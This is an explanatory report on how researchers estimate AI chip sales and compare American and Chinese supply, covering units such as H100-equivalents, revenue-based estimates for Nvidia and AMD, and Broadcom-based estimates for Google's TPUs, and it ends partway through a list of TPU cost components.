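# Tracking AI chip sales and the split between American and Chinese supply

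## AI chips, their supply chain and the units used to count them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work. The number of these chips a company or country can get limits how much AI it can develop and run, so governments now treat them as a matter of trade and security policy. No government or company publishes a full count of the AI chips sold, so researchers estimate sales from revenue, prices, component supply, power capacity and licence records. Two researchers with the same evidence can reach different totals because they count at different moments or in different units.

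### What an AI chip consists of

Engineers use the word "chip" both for a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and for the finished package, which may hold several dies. Here, "AI chip" always means the finished package.

Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes the three steps of production. First, designers turn a list of requirements into a physical layout suited to one factory process, which takes a year or longer for a leading chip. The factory then uses hundreds of separate operations to print the layout in layers onto a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. Finally, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and encases the ones that work. The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Current equipment also cannot print a single die much larger than about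 850 square millimetres.

That ceiling explains much of how a modern AI chip is built. The logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores the data and feeds it to the logic, as Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes open data on AI, explains in a study of Huawei's chips. HBM consists of stacked memory dies. The logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries thousands of very short wires between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks this way. The industry calls this joining step advanced packaging, and the dominant version is CoWoS, a process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

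High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from roughly half of component cost at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025 across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In the same data, these four companies took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and PCs use such wafers too. But they took some 80–85% of CoWoS packaging output once TSMC had expanded it, and nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025. Packaging and memory output therefore set a fairly tight upper limit on how many AI chips can have been made, which makes them much better than wafer output for checking sales estimates.

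### Who designs, makes, assembles, buys and uses the chips

Nvidia designs its AI chips, and TSMC fabricates the logic dies and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The finished chip usually goes to a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds it into a rack with processors, cables and cooling. A cloud company buys the rack, and an AI developer rents it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) trace this supply chain for the Bank of Italy in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They find server assembly the hardest stage to follow because it involves thousands of components and takes place in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

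The largest buyers are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some also commission custom chips, which are AI chips designed by or for one large buyer. For example, Google sets the overall architecture of its TPU, while the American chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Smaller buyers include AI-focused clouds such as CoreWeave, along with companies, research laboratories and government-backed projects that buy their own chips. The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent the vast majority of the chips they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI.

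Most of this industry belongs to one of two supply chains. In the American-designed chain, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the chips and TSMC makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan, using Korean and American memory and Dutch lithography machines. "American" therefore refers almost only to the designer. In the Chinese-designed chain, companies such as Huawei and Cambricon design the chips and Chinese plants increasingly make them, with SMIC fabricating the logic and CXMT beginning to supply the HBM. US export controls pushed the two chains apart, but the separation is incomplete. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled. The chains also don't divide customers by country, since Chinese companies have bought large numbers of American-designed chips, both legally and illegally.

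### Who publishes counts

Epoch AI maintains the broadest public set of figures. *AI Chip Sales* gives estimates by model and quarter for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, with Cambricon added later. The series starts in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2023 or 2024 for the other original vendors. *AI Chip Owners* divides the same chips among the companies that hold them, and *AI Chip Users* estimates how much computing the largest AI developers use, whoever owns the chips. Two further datasets cover components and, since October 2026, imports by country. All of these datasets are free and published with their methods.

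IDC, a market-research firm, counts chips shipped in China by vendor. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that these shares represent 678,000 Nvidia chips and 572,000 Huawei chips. IDC's survey also covers ten other Chinese makers. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether they included its newest chips, the B200 and B300, so nobody can confidently convert the shares into computing power.

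SemiAnalysis, an independent semiconductor research firm, estimates production volumes, server prices and costs, and sells much of its work to subscribers. Omdia, another research firm, estimates how many chips particular companies have deployed. Bank analysts publish for investors, and each tends to cover only part of the market. Morgan Stanley has forecast Trainium output from TSMC's packaging allocations, while Bernstein has estimated Huawei's volumes, HSBC the price of Nvidia's server racks, and UBS the margin Broadcom earns on custom chips. The public usually sees these numbers through the press.

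The trackers are not fully independent of one another. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which describes Epoch AI's methods, draws on all the firms just named except IDC. Its Huawei figures only combine other analysts' estimates, so agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis on Huawei counts as a single piece of evidence.

### At what stage a chip counts

Suppose a buyer receives an Nvidia chip in March. TSMC probably finished its logic dies in late December and packaged them with memory in January. Epoch AI assumes that logic fabrication precedes sale by 12 weeks, and that packaging and HBM precede it by 8. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler that still has to build the server and ship it. The data centre may then need weeks or months more to install the server and switch it on. Depending on which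 stage a researcher counts, the chip could fall in the last quarter of one year or any of the first three quarters of the next.

These are the usual stages, in order:

- Produced: the factory has finished the chip, including chips that the vendor holds unsold.
- Shipped: the chip has left the vendor.
- Booked as revenue: the sale appears in the vendor's accounts, generally on delivery to the immediate customer.
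- Delivered: the final buyer has the chip and can install it.
- Running: the chip is at work in a data centre.

Epoch AI's sales data are meant to count delivered chips, but they are based mostly on booked revenue, so the figures run somewhat ahead of deliveries. They exclude unsold stock. Epoch AI's component data, by contrast, cover everything that used wafers or memory in a given quarter, including unfinished chips, according to its *AI chip components documentation*. For some large sites without sales figures, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the data centre's capacity.

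Timing matters because the market grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that pace, two counts one quarter apart would differ by about 26% (two to the power of one-third) even if both were accurate. Timing can also distort comparisons between vendors. Epoch AI's study of Huawei compares the chips Huawei *produced* in 2025 with the chips Nvidia *sold*. The gap between the two companies is far too large for this mismatch to change the conclusion, but it could matter between closer rivals.

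Anyone computing a cumulative total must also decide when to stop counting a chip. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but the resulting error is small for now because recent sales are much larger than older ones.

### Chips, dollars, watts or computing power

The simplest unit is the chip, but even chip counts can be misleading. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced shipments of six million Blackwell GPUs. You et al. found from the small print on the slide that Huang was counting each of the two logic dies in a package as a GPU, so the number of chips was three million.

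A chip count also treats all chips as equal, which they are far from being. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the reference value, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit operation is one addition or multiplication on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format now common for both training and running models. The formula is:

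H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so one million TPU v7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, rewrote its control-list entry for AI chips in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and TPP is central to the revised entry:

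TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit width of the numbers

If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia's H20, a chip cut down for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, which is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is 0.15 of the H100's peak, so it takes between six and seven H20s to match one H100, and a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The conversion is useful because applicants for an export licence must state the total TPP of what they want to ship, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

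For most chips the two measures rank performance identically, since halving the bit width usually doubles the speed. Nvidia's B300 is an exception because its peak 4-bit speed, 13,500 trillion operations per second, is about three times its 8-bit speed instead of twice. One B300 therefore equals 3.4 H100s by TPP but about 2.3 by 8-bit operations. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit ratio in its sales data and the TPP ratio in its study of Huawei, so the H100e figures from the two are not directly comparable.

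Dollars are a convenient unit because companies report them, but chip prices reflect bargaining power as well as performance. SemiAnalysis puts Amazon's cost for a Trainium2 at about $4,000, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100, although the Trainium2 has two-thirds of the H100's peak speed. Amazon's chips therefore make up a very small share of the dollar total. Epoch AI's dollar totals also mix what outside customers pay for Nvidia and AMD chips with what Google pays Broadcom for TPUs, and they exclude servers and buildings.

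Power is the natural unit for comparing chips with electricity supply. Researchers multiply the number of chips by each chip's thermal design power, which is roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period. A whole data centre draws about twice as much as the chips alone, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity.

Epoch AI's data gives Nvidia's A100 sales in the first quarter of 2022 in four units: about 147,600 chips, 46,600 H100 equivalents, $1.77 billion and 59 megawatts. The choice of unit can considerably change a vendor's apparent share. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips but over 66% of computing capacity.

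### What peak specifications leave out

H100e and TPP are both based on the manufacturer's stated peak speed, which chips seldom sustain in use, since their arithmetic units can work only on data that has reached them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models four limits on running a language model: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and logic), network bandwidth between chips, and latency (the unavoidable delay in each exchange). Peak operations per second measures only arithmetic speed.

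An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second and, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. To keep its arithmetic units fully busy, it must perform about 590 operations for every byte it reads. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read through the model's stored weights for each new word or part of a word, and it uses each one-byte weight in one multiplication and one addition. That is two operations per byte, or about a third of one percent of the chip's peak. Operators can raise this by serving many users in one batch, so that each weight the chip reads is used for all of them, but they would need about 300 users at once to reach the peak, even ignoring the memory that each conversation takes up. When the chip reads a long prompt, it can process all the words together, so arithmetic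 is much more likely to be the limit.

The same specification can overstate one chip's usefulness and understate another's. The table compares four chips by peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The Ascend 950DT is Huawei's most capable chip of 2026.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | One million chips in H100e | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
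| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1,000,000 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1,000,000 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 150,000 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8,000 | 505,000 | 4.0 |

The H200 counts for no more H100e than the H100, yet NVIDIA lists it as 1.9 times faster at running Llama 2 70B, a mid-sized language model, because its memory is larger and faster. This is a vendor's figure for a favourable case, but the H200 is undoubtedly faster at this task. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's peak arithmetic performance but more memory bandwidth. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that about a million H20s were sold in 2024 for over $12 billion, or about $12,000 each, roughly half the price of an H100. Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, which helps to explain the price, but the H20 also delivers well over 15% of an H100's performance when generating text.

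Another option is to count memory bandwidth, which Epoch AI does by multiplying shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. Epoch AI also has an index that combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI, *AI chips*). If the index is sound, counting in H100e has greatly understated recent growth in the capacity to run agents.

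In other settings, peak performance overstates what chips deliver. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which spend part of their time exchanging results. Software also matters. Epoch AI judges CANN, the programming layer for Huawei's Ascend chips, far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and concludes that Huawei's real performance probably falls below its H100e rating. Direct measurement would settle some of this. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's open benchmark, which continuously reruns tests of popular serving software on hundreds of chips. But the results depend on the model, the software version and the speed each user expects, so a chip count weighted by these results would change with every update. H100e remains the common unit mostly because anyone can calculate it from a published specification and it doesn't change. It works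 for broad comparisons of stocks of chips, but is a poor basis for claims about what a given stock can do.

### How researchers express uncertainty

Nearly every figure in this field is an estimate. The better ones come with a 90% interval, the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Researchers usually find this range by Monte Carlo simulation, running the same calculation thousands of times with slightly different inputs.

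A hypothetical vendor has $10 billion in quarterly revenue. The researcher believes that AI chips brought in 60% to 80% of it and sold for an average of $20,000 to $25,000 each. A computer randomly picks a share and a price from those ranges, multiplies the revenue by the share and divides by the price to get the number of chips, repeating this perhaps 10,000 times. The result can be as low as 240,000 or as high as 400,000 chips, but results near those extremes are rare because both inputs must be near their limits at once. If every value in each range is equally likely, the median is about 311,000 chips, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are roughly 260,000 and 370,000. These percentiles are the ends of the interval, which contains 90% of the results.

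Most of Epoch AI's sales intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The range for the A100 batch of early 2022 is narrower, at 113,000 to 191,000 chips. Epoch AI's component estimates are more reliable for whole years than for single quarters, because a chip assigned to the wrong quarter usually still falls in the right year.

The simulation reflects only the uncertainty that the researcher builds into it. If the true price in the invented example were $30,000, all 10,000 runs would be wrong in the same direction, and the interval would not reflect the error. Epoch AI gives no intervals for its dollar totals because it has not modelled their uncertainty, which could still be large. Overlapping ranges for two companies' holdings of Nvidia chips do not necessarily mean that either company could be ahead. Part of each range comes from uncertainty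 about Nvidia's total chip sales, and a higher total would raise both companies' holdings together. With the total fixed, the ranges may no longer overlap.

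## Estimating sales from published revenue: Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it has sold. Dividing its AI chip revenue by the price customers paid would give an estimate, but the published revenue also covers software, servers and network equipment. The chips also sell at several prices, and most of the available price figures come from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI's revenue model addresses these problems one at a time, and its result can be checked against a chip count that Nvidia disclosed in late 2025. AMD discloses much less, so the same method gives a far less precise estimate.

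### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's Data Center division has two sources of revenue, Compute and Networking. Networking covers the switches, cables and other equipment that connect chips. Epoch AI excludes it and starts from Compute, which brought in $102.3 billion of the division's $115.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025.

Compute still includes some non-hardware revenue, mainly from software and a cloud service through which Nvidia rents out computing power. These brought in about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes hardware makes up 95% to 99% of Compute revenue. The cloud service runs mostly on chips that Nvidia sold to other companies and then rented back, so those chips are already in the sales count.

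The next step is to divide the hardware revenue among the chips. Since 2022 Nvidia has sold the A100, then the Hopper generation (H100 and H200), then Blackwell (B200 and B300). It doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives usually comment on the mix when they present the results. They put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter to January 2025, about a third of the total, and at nearly 70% of Compute for the following quarter. They were vaguer about the B300, reporting "tens of billions" of dollars in sales by July 2025, which Epoch AI takes to be perhaps half of Blackwell revenue. A quarter later, the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

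Epoch AI groups the H200 with the H100 because Nvidia never separated their sales, and it treats sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, as zero. It lists the versions made for China separately, although only the H20 sold for much less than the standard chips of its generation.

Finally, Epoch AI divides each chip's revenue by its average selling price, which is the revenue per chip after discounts:

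chips sold = Compute revenue × hardware share × the chip's share of hardware revenue ÷ average selling price

### One quarter worked through

The quarter to April 2025 is a good example because the chip mix is unusually clear. NVIDIA (2026) reported Compute revenue of $60.4 billion for the quarter to April 2026, up 77% from a year earlier, which implies $34.1 billion for the same quarter of 2025. If 97% of that was hardware, hardware revenue was $33.1 billion. Blackwell's 70% share was $23.2 billion, all assigned here to the B200 because the B300 was not yet shipping in volume. H20 sales were $4.6 billion, which leaves $5.3 billion for the H100 and H200. That is 16% of the total, within Epoch AI's estimate of 15% to 20% for the first half of 2025.

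The table applies Epoch AI's price ranges to these amounts. The central price for each range is its geometric mean (the square root of the product of the low and high prices), which is about $37,200 for the B200.

| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips at the highest price | Chips at the central price | Chips at the lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $23.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 552,000 | 623,000 | 703,000 |
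| H100 and H200 | $5.3 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 177,000 | 206,000 | 241,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 354,000 | 403,000 | 460,000 |
| Total | $33.1 billion | | 1,083,000 | 1,232,000 | 1,404,000 |

The estimate is therefore about 1.2 million chips, with a range of 1.1 to 1.4 million. The prices probably don't vary independently. For instance, a researcher who misjudges how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers will misjudge several prices in the same direction. If the prices did vary independently and each range were a 90% interval, the interval for the total would be narrower, at about 1.14 to 1.33 million. Uncertainty about the mix also widens the range.

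An error in the revenue mix changes the chip total most when the chips have very different prices. Moving $1 billion from the B200 to the H100 and H200 would add about 12,000 chips to the total, but moving it to the H20 would add about 61,000. The H20 made up a third of the chips in this quarter but only 14% of the revenue. Its share of computing power was even smaller, since 403,000 H20s equal about 60,000 H100e.

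### Matching the price to the revenue

Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers. For servers, the Compute figure also includes revenue from some of the other components, so dividing it by the price of a bare chip overestimates the number of chips sold.

For Hopper, the effect was probably modest. By one estimate of component costs, the price of an eight-chip H100 server, including networking, is about 38% higher than that of the chips alone. But a 2023 article estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia itself accounted for only 20% of its Data Center revenue, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled most of the rest. Based on those figures, the additional components made up 5–6% of the division's revenue, and some of that belonged to Networking. Epoch AI allows for server sales by choosing wide enough price ranges, rather than modeling them separately.

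This partly explains why Epoch AI's Hopper prices are higher than many of the published ones. SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* in September 2024 that the H100 was selling for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts, while Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000 for that year. The H200 also explains some of the difference, because it has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100. The extra memory adds roughly $1,000 to the production cost and, at Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%, roughly $4,000 to the price.

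Blackwell needs more adjustment because most of these chips are sold in the NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of them. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a rack with B200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the price pays for the equipment that connects the chips, which Nvidia books under Networking. Epoch AI uses Networking's share of Data Center revenue, 18% at the time, as a rough upper limit on this part. Subtracting 18% from SemiAnalysis's figures leaves about $36,000 to $40,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates $35,000 to $40,000, then widens this to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

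Dividing Compute revenue by the full rack price, without this adjustment, would undercount the chips sold. In the example above, a price of $46,500 would give 499,000 B200s instead of 623,000.

Epoch AI estimates the B300's price by adding 10% to 20% to the B200's, which gives $38,000 to $49,000. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory, which costs around $1,500 at $15 per gigabyte and adds about $6,000 to the price at a 75% margin. HSBC's price estimate is also about 15% higher for a rack with B300s than for one with B200s. Apple reportedly paid more, at $51,000 to $55,000 per chip, but it is not one of the largest buyers and its price covered the whole rack.

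The boundary between Compute and Networking revenue has also changed. According to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Sets The Datacenter Growth Bar Very High As Compute Sales Dip*, the cost of the server board used to include NVSwitch, which links the chips within a system, but in some Hopper and Blackwell racks NVSwitch is a separate component. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* attributes part of the 263% year-over-year growth in Networking revenue to these links in its Blackwell racks. A price estimated from Compute revenue therefore covers different parts for Blackwell than for most Hopper chips, and comparing the two will somewhat understate how much more customers now pay.

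### Fiscal and calendar quarters

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2027 is mostly calendar 2026. To convert Nvidia's chip counts to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. The same method works for revenue.

The first quarter of calendar 2026 contains the last 25 days of the fiscal quarter that ended on 25 January, and the first 65 days of the one that ended on 26 April. Each fiscal quarter had 91 days. Compute revenue was $51.3 billion in the earlier quarter and $60.4 billion in the later one, so the calculation is:

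(25 ÷ 91 × $51.3 billion) + (65 ÷ 91 × $60.4 billion) = $57.2 billion

Using the April quarter unchanged would have made the figure about 6% too high. When sales are growing, assuming a constant rate assigns too little revenue to the last 25 days of one quarter and too much to the first 65 days of the next, but these errors partly cancel. The assumption works less well for a new chip, whose first sales may nearly all fall in the last weeks of a quarter.

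The quarter to January 2027 will need extra care because it has 14 weeks instead of 13. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes this in its summary of Nvidia's filing. Nvidia expects company revenue of about $130 billion, which is 12% more than in the previous quarter but only 4% more per week.

### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips through October of that year, excluding China. His count of Blackwell dies for the same period converts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, with the Blackwell total made up of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s.

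The model's combined total of 6.84 million is only about 2% below Nvidia's 7 million because its Hopper estimate is 7.5% too high and its Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, and these errors offset each other. They offset less in computing power. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.3 H100s, the model's total is about 7% below Nvidia's.

Rounding could explain the whole Hopper difference, but not the Blackwell one. Huang's figure of 6 million dies should mean at least 5.5 million before rounding, or 2.75 million chips. Epoch AI offers three other explanations: it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, set its Blackwell prices too high in general, or underestimated the share of sales from cheaper versions.

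At the central prices, the model's 2.54 million Blackwell chips represent about $100 billion of revenue, or $39,000 each. Spread over 3 million chips, that revenue is $33,000 each, the bottom of the B200 range. Reassigning the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hopper chips to Blackwell would add about $9 billion and raise the average to $36,000. A wrong split between the generations can therefore explain part of the gap, but the average Blackwell price must also have been lower than Epoch AI assumed, unless Nvidia earned considerably more from Blackwell than its commentary suggests.

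Cheaper versions could plausibly explain a lower average price. Epoch AI uses the prices and specifications of the chips in rack systems, but standalone B200s and B300s cost slightly less, and the B100 costs even less. In March 2024, Huang priced a standalone B200 at $30,000 to $40,000. The cheaper versions are also less powerful, so if they explain the gap, the missing chips would add somewhat less computing power than the same number of rack-system chips.

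The Hopper result is a weaker test of the model than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's disclosure when it set its Hopper prices. Huang said the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Compute revenue to Hopper, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. It raised its 2024 and 2025 prices partly for this reason, and an overall average of about $30,000 lowers the estimate to 4.2 million. The extra $26 billion may include server components, L40 sales, software, and revenue that belongs to the A100 or Blackwell, or Huang may have rounded down. Epoch AI reports no such adjustment to its Blackwell prices, so the 15% shortfall is probably the better guide to how large the model's error can be when Nvidia discloses no chip counts.

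### Nvidia's sales through October 2026

Epoch AI's write-up of the model uses revenue up to October 2025, but it updated the dataset on 24 November 2026. The downloadable table, which You et al. describe as updated daily, is the better source for current counts.

Nvidia's later results allow a rough extension of the method. Data Center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to NVIDIA, more than double the figure of a year earlier. Compute revenue has become harder to separate out, however, because in 2026 Nvidia began to divide Data Center revenue by type of customer instead of type of product. Its May press release gave both breakdowns, but the August release from NVIDIA (2026) gives only the Data Center total of $89.0 billion.

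Networking's share of the division's revenue rose from 13% in the quarter to April 2025 to 20% a year later. The table assumes that this share was between 20% and 25% in the two most recent quarters, that 97% of Compute revenue came from hardware, and that every chip sold at Epoch AI's price for a B300 in a rack.

| Quarter ending | Data Center revenue | Compute revenue | Chips at $38,000–49,000 each |
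|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $51.3 billion | 1.0–1.3 million |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion | 1.2–1.5 million |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $67–71 billion (estimated) | 1.3–1.8 million |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $81–86 billion (estimated) | 1.6–2.2 million |

Under these assumptions, Nvidia sold between 5 and 7 million chips in twelve months. The upper figure would nearly equal the total number of Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped outside China by October 2025.

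The B300 price is a reasonable choice for mid-2026, since Jon Peddie Research (2026) attributes the growth in the July quarter to rising sales of that chip, also called Blackwell Ultra. Any remaining sales of Hopper chips and B200s would make the true count higher than the table's. However, Nvidia now offers its Vera processor on its own and has put an inference chip called the Groq 3 LPX into production. Neither is a GPU, but revenue from both probably counts as Compute, which would make the true count lower.

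The October figure is the least certain of the four. Nvidia began shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, during that quarter, but it gave neither a shipment count nor an average price, as Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. If these systems cost much more per chip than the B300, as price increases between recent generations suggest, the October estimate is too high. Tight supply may add to the uncertainty. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress described the company's sales outlook as supply-constrained, and Epoch AI was least sure of H100 prices in 2023, also a year of shortage.

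### Why AMD is harder to estimate

AMD's Instinct AI chips compete directly with Nvidia's. AMD's fiscal quarters closely match calendar quarters, so its figures need almost no conversion. However, AMD reports a single data-centre revenue figure that combines Instinct with EPYC, its ordinary server processors, and it does not regularly say how much comes from each. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate how much of AMD's figure to remove, which is more than half in most quarters, compared with between 1% and 5% for Nvidia.

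Epoch AI based its 2024 estimates for AMD on two disclosures from the company. AMD said that Instinct revenue for the year exceeded $5 billion, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said revenue from the MI300, the main Instinct chip that year, had passed $1 billion in the second quarter. For the other quarters, Epoch AI chose shares that rise steadily and add up to the annual figure. It had no comparable total for 2025, so it gives ranges for that year.

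| Quarter | AMD data-centre revenue | Estimated Instinct share | Estimated Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | 36% | over $1 billion (disclosed) |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
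| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

The lower shares in early 2025 reflect weak demand for the MI325X, a version of the MI300 with more memory, and US export controls on AMD's chip for China. The recovery in the third quarter reflects the launch of the MI350 series. These are sensible readings of AMD's commentary, but they are still judgements. Epoch AI's documentation gives Instinct's share in the third quarter of 2025 as 35% to 50% in its text, but as 40% to 53%, the range shown here, in its table.

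Prices add more uncertainty. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, the standard AI version of the MI300, and the bank Citi reports that Microsoft pays about $10,000. Epoch AI's range for the MI325X is $10,000 to $20,000, because large buyers probably got discounts while demand was weak. The MI350 series costs $22,000 to $30,000, depending on the model.

In 2024, AMD sold about 44,500 chips of a scientific model, the MI300A, for the American supercomputer El Capitan. At an estimated $6,000 to $7,500 each, they account for some $300 million of the $5 billion. If the rest came from the MI300X, AMD sold between 360,000 and 515,000 AI chips that year, less than half of Nvidia's total for the quarter to April 2025.

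The estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is much looser. If every Instinct chip sold that quarter belonged to the MI350 series, AMD would have sold between 50,000 chips (revenue of $1.5 billion at $30,000 each) and 109,000 chips ($2.4 billion at $22,000 each). Sales of older chips could also change the result. At $25,000 each, $2 billion of revenue means 80,000 chips, but if a quarter of that revenue came from older models at $12,500 each, the total would be 100,000.

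Epoch AI's documented estimates for AMD end with that quarter. Extending them requires the data-centre revenue from AMD's later reports and an estimate of Instinct's share of it in each new quarter. On revenue of $4.34 billion, an error of ten percentage points in that share changes the count by about 17,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly a fifth of the 80,000 estimated above. A new annual figure from AMD for Instinct revenue would therefore improve the estimates more than better price reports would.

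## Estimating chips that companies build for themselves: Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres. They earn no sales revenue from the chips they install there, so analysts cannot estimate the number of chips by dividing revenue by price. Cloud customers pay to use these chips, but rental income depends on hours and rates, so it is a poor guide to how many chips are installed.

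Researchers have used two methods to estimate how many chips Google and Amazon build for themselves. For Google, they use the accounts of Broadcom, which handles production of the TPU and reports its AI revenue. This gives about 2.7 million TPUs for 2025. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI counted the chips in known data centres and scaled up the count. It estimated 2.5 million chips, but Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

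### What Google pays Broadcom

Broadcom's AI revenue combines custom chips with networking equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Broadcom's managers have put custom chips at roughly 65% to 70% of the total. AI revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, so custom chips brought in roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta disclosed its payments to Broadcom, which totaled $987 million, because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that amount leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

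Broadcom's AI revenue was $20 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November 2025. At a 65% share, custom chips accounted for $13 billion of that. Epoch AI assigns about 90% of the custom-chip revenue, or roughly $12 billion, to Google. Other analysts' estimates run from $11 billion to $13 billion. Epoch AI also scaled up the 2024 figure by about 75%, the growth in Google's capital spending, which gives $12 billion to $13 billion. The top of that range can't be right, since it would leave nothing for Broadcom's other custom-chip customers.

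### What a TPU costs

To turn spending into chips, Epoch AI needs the price Google pays, which neither company publishes. It therefore estimates what each TPU costs to produce and adds Broadcom's profit. The production estimate, called a bill of materials, has four parts:

- Logic die: the price of a wafer divided by the number of working dies it yields. If a wafer cost $18,000 and held 60 dies, of which 70% worked, each good die would cost about $430.
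- Memory: the chip's HBM capacity multiplied by the price per gigabyte.
- Advanced packaging: the cost of TSMC's CoWoS process, which Epoch AI infers from TSMC's packaging revenue and reports of how much capacity each customer has.
- Auxiliary parts: power delivery, the circuit board, and the assembly and testing of the module.

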